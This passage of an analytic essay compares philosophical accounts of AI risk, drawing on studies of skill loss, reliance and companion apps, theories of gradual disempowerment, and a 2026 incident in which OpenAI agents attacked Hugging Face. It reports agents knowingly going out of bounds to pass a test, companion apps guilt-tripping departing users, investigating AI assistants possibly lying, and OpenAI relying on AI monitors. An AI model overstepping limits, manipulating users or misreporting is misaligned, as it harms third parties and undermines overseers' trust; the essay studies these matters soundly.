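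A dispute at OpenAI is harder to interpret. In the autumn of 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, gives both sides. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, and say they had warned that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand. Anthropic has given METR staff much the same access as its own employees, except to model designs. Companies have legitimate secrets, but outsiders can't judge whether a particular secret also hides a danger, so critics have a good reason to want a regulator who can.

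### Skill, reliance and companionship

Researchers can test the predictions of the accounts centred on tools and relationships by studying ordinary users. In a 2015 paper, Shannon Vallor warned of "moral deskilling", the loss of practice in making moral judgments. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, had made a similar point about technical skill in 1983, noting that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators competent but leaves them to handle rare emergencies. Sherry Turkle suggested in *Alone Together* (2011) that people who find companionship in machines may come to expect less of one another.

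The best evidence on learning comes from a randomised experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with neither, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students with the hinting version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Vallor's worry seems to apply to only some designs. Andrew Feenberg, who thinks users can reopen design choices, would probably have expected this.

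Adults can have the same problem. In a trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in January 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The trial was one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career. The Polish study of doctors doing colonoscopies is closer to real work, but it wasn't randomised.

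In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine whether people handed over their judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe cases, such as Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting him, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at that rate, a popular service could have thousands of severe cases a day. They were more common when people discussed relationships. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal messages and seemed to send them word for word.

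Users gave higher ratings to the conversations that were more likely to weaken their judgment. This is close to Peter-Paul Verbeek's point about tools that shape their users' choices, and it is awkward for a developer who trains models on ratings. However, ratings only record what users thought at the time, and some users may have later regretted following advice they approved of.

The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a person, at least for a while. The trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues linked heavier use to loneliness, but it gave every participant a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one. We can't tell from these results whether the chatbot that kept the widow company in the evenings helped or harmed her.

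Companies' conduct is easier to judge. De Freitas and colleagues also examined 1,200 farewells that users sent to six popular companion apps. The apps answered about two fifths of them by trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or using a similar tactic. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Some people stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, which is weak evidence of a caring relationship. Care ethicists would object to the manipulation, and critical theorists could add that a company that earns money from attention has a reason to use it.

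None of this evidence involves anything close to a catastrophe. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a better guide to how dependence on AI could matter in one. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues some 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators couldn't read them all, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been instances of the same model. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators couldn't rule out that the assistants had lied. They were skilled and careful, but they thought they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

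### Analytic philosophers on gradual risk

People have long worried that they could lose control to technology without any revolt by machines. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner called it "reverse adaptation" when people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a school that buys software to mark multiple-choice tests may gradually stop setting essays. Recent work on AI risk has reached similar conclusions using analytic philosophy and social science.

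Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Toby Ord took the decisive view in 2020, when he wrote that an existential catastrophe is by its nature a single moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms that people usually call ethical or social risks, such as surveillance and manipulation, could instead build up until they pass a critical threshold. If she is right, the division between AI safety and AI ethics rests partly on a mistake about how catastrophes happen.

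Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could come about in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies have had to take some notice of ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, customers or soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people could lose their influence without any single breakthrough or any hostile machine. Companies might replace staff to keep up with competitors, and governments might then depend more on taxes from AI companies than on the people who vote. (Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Claude and ChatGPT helped with the writing and editing.)

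Adam Bales, formerly of the Global Priorities Institute, set out a polycrisis model of AI risk in 2025. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more harm than they would separately. Suppose a society can cope with any one of three crises but not with all of them, and each has a 10% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But a financial crash might raise the chance of political collapse to 50%, and both together might raise the chance of a war to 80%. The chance of all three is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4%, or 40 times as high. An analyst who studied each crisis separately could see the same three 10% risks in both cases. (The figures are invented.)

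The earlier traditions get only patchy credit for this. Kasirzadeh presents her hypothesis as drawing on harms that AI ethicists already study. In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues say they are generalising a 2018 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz and a 2023 paper by Levin Brinkmann and others on machines and culture, but they don't name Winner or the Frankfurt School there. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the mechanisms proposed by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, calls gradual scenarios a "new class" of account. These scenarios are fairly new to research on existential risk, but the worry behind them is much older. Even the word "polycrisis" goes back to a 1993 book by the French thinker Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern.

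Researchers who don't cite a tradition may have ignored it, or they may have reached the same conclusion independently, which would make the conclusion more credible. Complete independence is unlikely, because many people who haven't read Winner have met these ideas in novels, films or arguments about capitalism. In a newer paper, Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why institutions served people in the past. Others can look for signs that this reason is weakening, such as a fall in the share of tax that comes from wages, whereas Winner's concept is harder to test in this way. Two or three years is still too short to confirm a theory about gradual change.

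### Three sets of questions about the same incident

Each account would have led OpenAI to ask different questions in June 2026. The agent-centred account would have led it to assume that capable agents will use any opening that helps with their task, including one nobody intended. This was the most useful warning before the attack, and the other traditions had nothing comparable. But people looking for an agent that patiently schemes toward its own goals might still have overlooked agents that were trying hard to pass a test.

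Critical theorists would have asked who could stop the test, and whether any of those people worked outside the company. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about who can stop a run, but the people who decide are still its own employees. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Critical theorists had paid much less attention, however, to machines that act against their owners' interests. Three months before the attack, Crary had doubted that language models could reflect on their impulses as agents do. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, while many more noticed that it was out of bounds and went ahead. She could reply that producing those words isn't reflection, but the security breach at Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents had reflected.

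A care ethicist might have asked who was responsible for acting on what the internal team saw in May. Tronto's distinction between noticing a need and taking responsibility for it describes that failure well, but it would also describe most failures in large organisations. Philosophers of technology would have asked whether people could still check the agents' work without help from other AI systems. OpenAI has responded by having more AI systems monitor its agents, and reasonably expects this to catch such attacks sooner. This makes it more important that some of its staff can still tell when the monitors are wrong.
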